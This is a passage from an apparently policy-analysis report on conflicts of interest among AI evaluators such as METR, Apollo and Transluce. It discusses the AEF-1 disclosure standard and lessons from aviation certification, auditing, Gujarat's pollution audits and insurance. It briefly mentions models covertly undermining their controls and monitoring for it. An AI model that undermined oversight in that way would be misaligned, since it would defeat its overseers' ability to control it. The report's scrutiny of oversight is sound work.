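Apollo Research, which sells evaluations, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). It also said that a separate team would sell safety products, starting with software to monitor AI agents. One of the four questions in Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to undermine its controls. A worrying answer would help sell monitoring software. Apollo has also worked with OpenAI to stress-test OpenAI's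 training against covert behaviour, so it may now have to judge methods it helped examine. Accountants treat reviewing one's own earlier work as a threat to independence even when no money is involved.

### Jobs, friends and the next invitation

People move between developers, evaluators and the charities that fund them. A researcher who used to work for a developer may still feel loyalty or a grudge, or own shares in the company. The prospect of a future job can matter more, because the developer may still be deciding whether to make an offer. The company being assessed is always a possible employer for an evaluator's best researchers, and it would pay them much more.

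Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are hard to count. Gyges, who argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also acknowledged that it worked from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosted some of those employees.

The best evidence that ties affect evaluators' work comes from METR itself. In its report on the early 2026 exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this dependence had influenced the exercise. Companies could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not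 to invite comparisons between the companies.

A careful evaluator might drop a weak and marginal claim even without a conflict of interest. But METR also avoided comparisons between companies, which would have been useful to customers and regulators. METR stands by its conclusions, and it had little to gain from giving this account, so the account is more credible than a critic's suspicion would be. It also describes a conflict that no individual's disclosure form would reveal, because everyone at an evaluator wants to be invited back.

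### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have written a standard for their own independence. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 research organisations, published AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). It covers evaluators' independence, their access to the developer's systems and what they tell readers about both.

AEF-1 rules out some ties and requires evaluators to disclose others. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose potential conflicts relevant to each evaluation. These disclosures include any stake the developer or a competitor holds in the evaluator, and whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for either.

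The standard ends with a checklist that turns these requirements into questions. The evaluator answers them about itself and publishes the answers with its report. One question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". A definite yes or no is more useful than a general assurance of integrity, because an outsider who finds contrary evidence can show which answer is wrong. But the checklist can only reveal the ties it asks about, so an evaluator can answer every question truthfully without disclosing its most important tie.

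In September 2026, after several chief executives had endorsed embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for stricter terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter says that developers should not own or govern the evaluators they embed or have other significant commercial business with them, and that evaluators should keep full editorial control and accept no reward that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. That would make it harder for one evaluator's ties to determine what the public hears, unless the organisations all share the same ties.

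According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR has reported that its staff contributed to AEF-1. Evaluators helped set the standard by which others judge their independence. Doctors and accountants have done the same, and few other people knew enough about AI evaluation to write a first version. But evaluators have an interest in a standard that their existing arrangements can meet. Governments have also begun to consider the question. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop held by the EU's AI Office.

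### What the checklist misses

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) discusses the omissions. Its simplest objection is that the employment question covers only people who work for a developer at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the company last month, or who has just finished consulting for it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals normally ask about a period of years. *PNAS*, for example, counts any competing interest from the 48 months before submission.

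Bak-Coleman gives examples of recent ties that the question would not reveal. One researcher consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card, then helped write a Transluce report that evaluated the same model. Tom Cunningham reportedly criticised OpenAI's research team as he left for METR, where he worked on a report about four developers, including OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. Readers might worry about a grudge as much as about loyalty, and would want to know about the job in either case.

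In a more serious case, one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the autumn 2026 assessment of the company. METR correctly answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman cites the disclosures in METR's report as his source, so METR seems to have revealed the talks even though the checklist didn't ask about them. This is to METR's credit, but an organization with lower standards could have left out the talks and still completed the checklist truthfully.

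To show how the gaps combine, Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. A charity set up by one of the company's investors funds the new organisation. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job with a much higher salary and new shares. The evaluator also fears that a harsh report would end his access. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts might still apply, but the evaluator would decide what was relevant.

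In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) is mainly concerned about donors. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and treats risks from AI as a priority. He asks whether the public would accept a group called "Cleaner Futures" as an independent evaluator of BP and Shell if a charity linked to those companies' investors funded it.

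The analogy is fair about appearances but weaker on actual influence. A donor's shares would matter most if the donor could direct the evaluator's work, or if the evaluator expected gifts to stop after a bad report. Bak-Coleman does not show that either is the case, and says his point concerns the structure and public perception of it as well as real influence. Donors who worry about AI may also want a critical evaluator, even one that lowers the value of their shares.

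Other critics suspect these organisations of the opposite bias. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism. People who think that movement exaggerates the dangers of AI would expect its evaluators to be too alarmed, while people who worry about its investments would expect them to be too reassuring. An evaluator could have both biases, for example by overstating the danger from AI in general while trusting one company too much.

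### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges goes further than Bak-Coleman and argues that METR's ties and weak powers make it unfit for the role Anthropic has given it. An accountant with comparable social ties to a client would probably have to step aside. The companies also give METR free tokens, which are their main product and which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR told the press it had about 35 employees, far too few to watch a company that employs thousands.

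The argument about indirect funding is more speculative. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion is right, a grant that passes through another institution gives the original donors less control than a direct one.

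METR gets its money from a wide range of foundations and individuals, and from a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest and discloses in its reports any that remain. Under its policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, METR should record the full details of a staff member's potential conflict and what that person contributed, then consider whether publishing all this would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment".

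This is a better test than asking staff whether they feel biased, since people are poor judges of their own bias. It can also catch ties that a fixed list would leave out, such as a sibling's shares or a job offer. Its weakness is that METR decides what the reasonable outsider would think. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. That would address the weakness directly and cost little compared with the trust at stake.

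METR has published findings that a captured evaluator would have been reluctant to publish, such as its criticism in May of Anthropic's case on automated research and its doubts in November about the early warning threshold. These findings are good evidence that METR will correct an important client on details. They are weaker evidence about how it would behave if the stakes were higher, because in both cases it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, and it has not yet had to tell Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to use.

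Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's powers, but an organization can produce accurate information without them. A reader can reasonably trust METR's account of a flawed survey while doubting that METR could stop Anthropic from doing anything.

### What authors have to disclose

Medicine has more detailed rules for people who write about a product they have an interest in. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a disclosure form that many journals use. Authors list all support for the work, however old. For the previous 36 months, they also list grants, consulting fees, payments for lectures, travel costs and unpaid roles on boards, along with any shares and patents. The committee tells authors to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish. OpenAI's older contracts required the company's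 written approval before publication, so an evaluator who followed that advice could hardly have signed one.

Some medical bodies also limit what an expert with a conflict of interest may do. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a tie to a competitor's product as relevant when they write treatment guidelines. As Bak-Coleman explains, a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

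Machine-learning conferences require less disclosure. NeurIPS requires accepted papers to include a declaration of funding and competing interests. At ICML and ICLR, the other two leading conferences, the detailed conflict rules mainly keep reviewers from judging papers by their own colleagues. These rules help make reviewing fair, but readers learn little from them about what an author would gain if a safety method became popular.

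A developer's safety paper usually names the authors' employer, so readers can infer that the authors have a salary and probably shares. It seldom discloses how much those shares are worth, whether anyone's bonus depends on the project, or whether lawyers and press officers asked for changes. Many such papers appear on the company's own website, where no independent editor asks for this information.

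Transluce's disclosure gives percentages and names the companies, so readers can judge whether its support from people in the AI industry is large enough to matter. They would have learned almost nothing if it had said only that it "receives some support from people in the AI industry". Its policy also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

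Even this disclosure is incomplete, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there when making the gift. The 32% would therefore exclude a gift from an outside investor, or from someone who had left Anthropic a week earlier with a large shareholding. Asking donors about their largest AI holdings would give readers a better measure of these financial ties, though some donors might give elsewhere rather than answer.

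### Does disclosure work?

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found problems with two assumptions that people usually make when they demand disclosure. The first is that readers will discount a conflicted expert's advice by about the right amount, and the second is that disclosure won't change the advice the expert gives. The researchers asked students to estimate the value of the coins in several jars. These estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and received a suggestion from an adviser, another student who had examined it more closely.

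Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and only some of their estimators knew this.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. On average, they estimated $6.02 below the advisers' suggestions when they knew about the incentive and $3.35 below when they did not, a difference of $2.67. But the advisers raised their suggestions by $4.00 when the estimators knew, so the estimates were $1.33 higher with disclosure than without it. Disclosure increased the conflicted advisers' earnings and reduced those of the estimators it should have protected.

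Cain, Loewenstein and Moore offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. An evaluator who has disclosed a tie could feel that allowing for bias is now the reader's responsibility and examine their own judgement less carefully.

The advisers in the experiment were strangers who had no reputation to protect and would never have to defend their advice. METR and Transluce publish under their own names, and later evidence may prove them wrong, so they should be less tempted to exaggerate than the advisers were. But anyone who reads a disclosure has the same difficulty as the estimators. They know that the adviser has an incentive, but not how much it has changed the advice.

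In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied how readers respond to funding disclosures. They sent American internists summaries of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 doctors, about half of those approached, replied. The researchers randomly varied whether a trial's methods were strong, medium or weak, and whether the funding statement named a drug company, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, a public funder) or was missing.

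The doctors' odds of giving a higher rating for willingness to prescribe were about three times as great after a strong trial as after a medium one. Company funding cut those odds to about half (0.52 times) what they were with NIH funding, and the effect was about the same for strong and weak trials. At that ratio, if 50% of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34% would do so after an otherwise identical company-funded trial.

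The doctors still gave weight to good company research. Multiplying the two effects (3.07 × 0.52) gives about 1.6, so a strong company trial did better than a medium NIH one. Some discount was also reasonable, since Cochrane's reviewers found that sponsored trials favour the product more often even when their methods look as good as those of other trials. But a funding statement gave the doctors no way to adjust the discount, so a company that registered its trial and gave outsiders all the data would lose as much credibility as one that did neither.

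Unlike the advisers with the coins, the researchers in these invented trials could not change their findings in response to disclosure, so the two experiments measured different effects. In AI evaluation, disclosure may have both effects, making readers suspicious of all work with a disclosed tie, including the most careful, and making a few evaluators less careful.

Requiring disclosure can do more good before the work begins. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, having to disclose it made them more likely to refuse, because they preferred to report that they had none. A published rule about disclosing job talks with developers might similarly lead evaluators to postpone such talks until an assessment was over.

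### When an evaluator should step aside

Universities manage researchers' conflicts of interest rather than leaving that to readers alone. MIT requires its researchers to disclose conflicts promptly to an officer and a committee, who then manage them. Someone who can see the details and change the team can do more with a disclosure than a reader who learns of the conflict after publication.

Disclosing a tie is enough when readers can check the work themselves. If an evaluator publishes its questions, transcripts and scoring rules, critics can rerun the analysis, so it matters little that a donor owns shares in the developer. Disclosure may also be enough when a tie is small, old or indirect and someone without that tie has reviewed the conclusion. Such ties probably include a consulting job three years ago or a modest gift from a former employee of the developer.

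Recusal makes more sense when the tie is current and readers must rely on the evaluator's judgement. Talks about a job with the developer are a current tie, and readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment had to rely on METR's judgement. An evaluator in that position should leave the team when serious talks begin. If nobody else has the necessary knowledge, the team could compromise by following the cardiologists' rule, which lets the person explain the technical evidence but not vote on the verdict.

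The leader of an evaluation organisation cannot easily step aside from all its work on a major developer, so a leader who owns shares in that developer should sell them. Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, they should be easier to sell. Giving them to a relative would not remove the conflict of interest, as Bak-Coleman's hypothetical case shows.

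None of these remedies removes an evaluator's wish to be invited back, since it cannot recuse its whole staff. The evaluator can publish the terms on which a company may end its access, and the company can commit to several years of access so that one harsh report does not endanger the next evaluation. Going further would require someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluator, as the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes.

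## What happened in other industries when the firm supplied or paid its own checker?

The US aviation regulator lets aircraft makers use their own engineers to certify much of their work. Companies hire the auditors who check their accounts, and factories in many countries hire the people who measure their pollution. Governments have tried to make these checkers more reliable by changing who employs, chooses or pays them, and by having someone else check their work. These reforms have had mixed results, and several proposals for AI borrow from them.

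### Company engineers who certify aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new US airliner before anyone can sell or fly it in the country. It delegates much of this work to engineers who stay on the manufacturer's payroll but act for the FAA when they decide whether a design meets the rules. It has done so for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. Other countries' regulators do the same. The current scheme, which dates from 2005, was meant to leave familiar, low-risk designs to company engineers so that the FAA could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

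Delegation went much further on the Boeing 737 MAX. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people. In both, new flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

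Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and described the condition as "catastrophic". Boeing withheld this result from the FAA, according to a summary by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020).

The engineers who represented the FAA inside Boeing raised several safety problems with the company. They did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In an internal Boeing survey in November 2016, 39% of these engineers said they had experienced "undue pressure". Less than a year earlier, the FAA had tried to protect their independence through a legal settlement in which the two heads of Boeing's certification unit promised not to advocate for the company.

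The committee's staff also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's technical experts, once over the MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a survey of the FAA's certification staff, 56% said that too much outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Government employees might therefore have missed or tolerated some of the same faults.

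Delegating certification work to manufacturers has a better overall record than the Boeing 737 MAX suggests. US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Pilots, airlines and air traffic controllers also contributed to this safety record, but it still suggests that an engineer on the company's payroll can be a useful checker.

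Congress kept delegation when it reformed the system in December 2020. The new law stops the FAA from delegating approval of key safety features and requires the agency to authorise each company engineer who acts for it, according to Travel Weekly's *Pilots praise beefed-up FAA aircraft certification*. Companies may not put undue pressure on these engineers or give them work unrelated to certification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. Supervisors who interfere can face civil penalties, and manufacturers' employees gained whistleblower protections (AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* lists the main provisions). A section of the U.S. Congress' *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* on disclosing safety-critical information addresses the gap that let Boeing's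 engineers keep their concerns inside the company.

The law ordered an expert review of how Boeing used its delegated powers. The reviewers reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the engineers, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. A law can punish such pressure, but it can't easily take away a company's control over the pay and jobs of the checkers it employs. Safety researchers at an AI developer are vulnerable in the same way and don't have that legal protection.

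### Rating agencies and auditors

Credit-rating agencies are separate companies from the firms they rate, so those firms cannot fire an agency's staff or cut their pay. But a bank selling a bond usually chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could try another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, then cut those ratings sharply when the housing market collapsed.

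Two studies give better evidence of bias than the collapse itself, because the collapse also surprised many people who had no stake in the ratings. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) summarise both in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team that monitored complex debt securities judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

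In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings up front. An agency would then keep its fee even if the issuer disliked the result, but the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

Auditors had a further conflict of interest because they also sold consulting to the companies they audited. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. After Enron's collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling many other services to companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work and can fine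 them. Three former heads of the US securities regulator favored a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt one.

The evidence that consulting fees corrupted audits is weaker than the Enron story suggests. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a financially troubled client might fail, perhaps because they feared lawsuits and damage to their reputations. But auditors who sell no consulting also have a conflict of interest, because they want the client to renew the audit.

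Inspecting auditors' work seems to have helped more. Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whose auditors worked in countries that kept American inspectors out. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The study was observational, and countries that block foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result fits that of a randomised experiment in India.

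### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards: auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants usually paid less for an audit than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up the results.

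Duflo and her colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose about half of the plants and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
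- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to those of the independent engineers.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system, so they could compare auditors' accuracy in the two groups.

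| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that independent engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. The reform greatly reduced false reporting but did not end it, since auditors still reported far too many plants as just below the limit.

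In Gujarat, many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new one, which changed their incentives. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. A developer's safety staff or an outside evaluator may have integrity, but that may not be enough to keep their incentives from affecting what they report.

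When the researchers measured emissions about six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The worst polluters made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

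The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator seldom did more than send letters or citations to plants slightly over the limit, but it threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where readings were over 10 times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour at the plants that faced the harshest penalties. Similarly, an honest evaluation of an AI model may change little if nobody will act on a bad result.

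The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. But reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. Duflo and her colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, because auditors could have kept the extra money. Random assignment alone might also have failed if the fee had been too low to pay for real measurements. The researchers also warn that the effects could fade over time, for instance if the independent engineers started colluding with the auditors.

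By a tentative estimate, the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. Gujarat later changed its scheme to reduce conflicts of interest, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). India's 2025 national rules assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), but Mongabay India notes that the rules do not address the conflict that arises from who pays the auditors.

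The spot checks would be harder to copy in AI. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney within days and repeat the measurement. A second AI evaluator could also repeat a random fifth of the first one's tests of hacking or biology skills. But two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model would undermine human control, which is the question that worries Cotra, and nobody could tell which of them deserved the bonus.

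### Inspectors who work on site for the state

Nuclear plants and large banks have inspectors who work full-time on site but are paid by the government. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant and reassigns them after at most seven years. The industry funds most of the commission's budget through compulsory fees, but a plant's owner can't choose its inspectors or stop paying after a bad report.

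Teams of examiners from federal agencies work inside the largest American banks. The agencies generally limit the lead examiner's time at one bank to about five years, and federal law bars many senior examiners from taking a job there for a year after they leave government. Examiners can demand documents, and their agencies can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its executives.

These powers did not stop examiners from deferring to the banks before the 2008 crisis. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and described a culture in which staff feared contradicting their superiors and deferred too much to the banks. Staff had to reach internal consensus on findings over several rounds, which tended to soften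 them. One person told Beim they had seen supervisors captured by the bank within three weeks of arriving.

If deference can set in within weeks, moving examiners after five years is far too late to prevent it. But shorter postings have a drawback, because a new examiner may need many months to understand a large bank. Beim's interviews also suggest that rotation would solve only part of the problem, because examiners were too close to the banks and also afraid of their own bosses.

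Supervisors can also find a problem and fail to act on it. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them. Nuclear inspectors have also missed damage that developed over years while they worked at a plant. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had resident inspectors throughout that time, discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid.

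Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors is only partly right. Both work inside the company, but the evaluators' position is much weaker.

| | Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The government | A private organisation, such as METR |
| Basis for access | Law | An agreement with the developer |
| If the company refuses a request | The regulator can order it to comply and penalise it | The evaluator can complain to the company and often tell the public |
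| If they find a serious danger | The regulator can restrict or stop operations | The evaluator can warn the company and, within its contract, the public |
| Length of stay | Years, with limits set by the regulator | From six weeks to an open-ended period, as agreed with the developer |

Bank examiners deferred to banks even though no bank could dismiss them. An embedded AI evaluator whose access depends on the developer's goodwill has more reason to defer, and METR has admitted that its need for good relationships influenced its work. But AI evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can. METR could publicly contradict Anthropic's account of the company's progress. The law keeps most bank examination findings confidential, so an examiner who publicly contradicted a bank in this way could be breaking the law.

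The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for AI modelled on oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Without such procedures, publication can still embarrass a developer into fixing a problem, but only if enough people notice and care.

### A pooled fund for AI assessments

A developer would have less influence over its evaluators if it didn't pay them directly. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading companies contribute to a common fund, which would choose and pay assessors much as the central pool did in Gujarat. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, which is similar to what a large American company pays for its financial audit. They also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period.

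A voluntary fund would still depend on the companies as a group, because they could leave or cut their payments together if its assessors became too critical. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, but they also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That might be the quickest way to start, though the fund would be assessing the Forum's own members.

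Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue for a compulsory levy instead. They point to the board that inspects auditors, which collects fees from public companies by law, and to the FDA, which since 1992 has charged drug companies to review their products. They contrast these with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about online content. Meta irrevocably put $130 million into a trust for the Oversight Board, but the board still needs Meta to add more money.

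Under their plan, a separately governed administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. It would also keep a reserve for repeating evaluations and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. The reserve could pay for spot checks like those used in Gujarat.

A compulsory fund needs legislation, and the companies that would pay for it will lobby over its terms. The administrator could also develop favourites. Evaluators who once wanted to please a developer might instead want to please the administrator, who may prefer work that causes no political trouble. The plan includes published rules, fixed terms for the people who award contracts and a yearly audit to limit this. Kalkar and her colleagues also have an interest in the plan, since several of them work for organisations in AI evaluation,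 a field that would receive the money.

### Assigning the evaluator

Pooling the money would help less if developers could still choose who assessed them, because evaluators would still compete to be chosen. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the fund's administrator assign the work, after considering each evaluator's skills, security and conflicts of interest. A company could object that the evaluator had a specific conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement. Similarly, Britain's financial regulator sometimes appoints an outside expert to review a firm at the firm's expense, although it can also let the firm make the appointment.

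Random assignment works best when many qualified people can do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all making the same standard measurements. AI has far fewer evaluators, and they specialise. Suppose eight organisations met the basic requirements, but only three could assess biological risks and two of those three had financial ties to the developer. Only one organisation would be eligible, so the developer could predict its evaluator and start building a friendly relationship with it years in advance.

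Recognised standards are part of what is missing. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes capable organisations that do much of their work from scratch and lack shared standards for showing that they are trustworthy. Fathom promotes a system of licensed private verifiers, so it has a reason to stress the gap, but Kalkar and colleagues agree that nobody yet has the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators. An administrator would struggle to assign work fairly without a way to tell which evaluators were qualified.

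Established firms could fill some of the gap. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) notes that firms from traditional financial services have reputations to lose, while new AI specialists know the technology better but have less reputation at stake. That might make the established firms more careful, but Arthur Andersen's reputation did not prevent its audit failures at Enron. Pairing the two kinds of firm on one assessment might combine their strengths, but it would cost more and give more people access to the developer's secrets.

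Better pay could attract more evaluators in time. The higher fixed fee in the Gujarat experiment drew interest from more auditors than it had plants for them to audit. But AI developers pay the same specialists far more than evaluators can, and training new specialists takes years. Until there are more evaluators, an administrator could assign them at random to routine tests that many organisations can run. For specialised work, it could choose evaluators openly and have a second organisation repeat part of the work.

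Assigned evaluators would also need a legal right of access. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit its audit. Without a right of access, a developer that disliked its evaluator could cite security and supply too little information for a useful assessment.

### Insurers who pay for mistakes

An insurer has a reason to judge risk accurately even when assessing its own customer, because it pays for the damage if it is too lenient. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) therefore proposes making developers carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would assess the developers, perhaps by hiring the same evaluators that work for developers now, and could refuse to renew a policy unless a developer fixed a problem.

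Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because a faulty appliance usually hurts the people who bought it. Much of the danger from AI falls on people who never bought the product, so customers can't be relied on to demand careful testing.

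Insurers may also pay for precautions that no single company would. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer covering several AI developers might similarly pay for research on containing models, because the insurer would save money on claims from all of them.

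Insurers may not want the job. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to verify customers' security. An insurer in that position would charge a developer more but might not make it safer.

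Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks, such as satellite launches and nuclear reactors, before they had a record of losses. They could charge more to developers that are hard to assess, which would reward openness. Policies could run for a year, and a major change such as a new training run could trigger a fresh assessment. These answers are reasonable for ordinary harms, such as a faulty agent that destroys a customer's data, because an insurer would soon learn from claims whether its prices were too low.

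An insurer's incentives to judge risk accurately do not work for a catastrophe. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to pay claims, and a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year. But the insurer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year, and competition will push the premium towards that figure, which is 1% of the expected damage. The insurer would also look like a good judge of risk for many years, because the catastrophe would probably not happen in that time.

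Governments and companies could cover more of the loss. Under US law, every nuclear operator contributes if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that plant's insurance, and Weil suggests similar shared liability for AI developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that this would lead developers to monitor one another and share safety technology, much as large American law firms have formed mutual insurers despite competing for clients. Shared liability could also give developers a reason to keep quiet about a dangerous practice they all followed.

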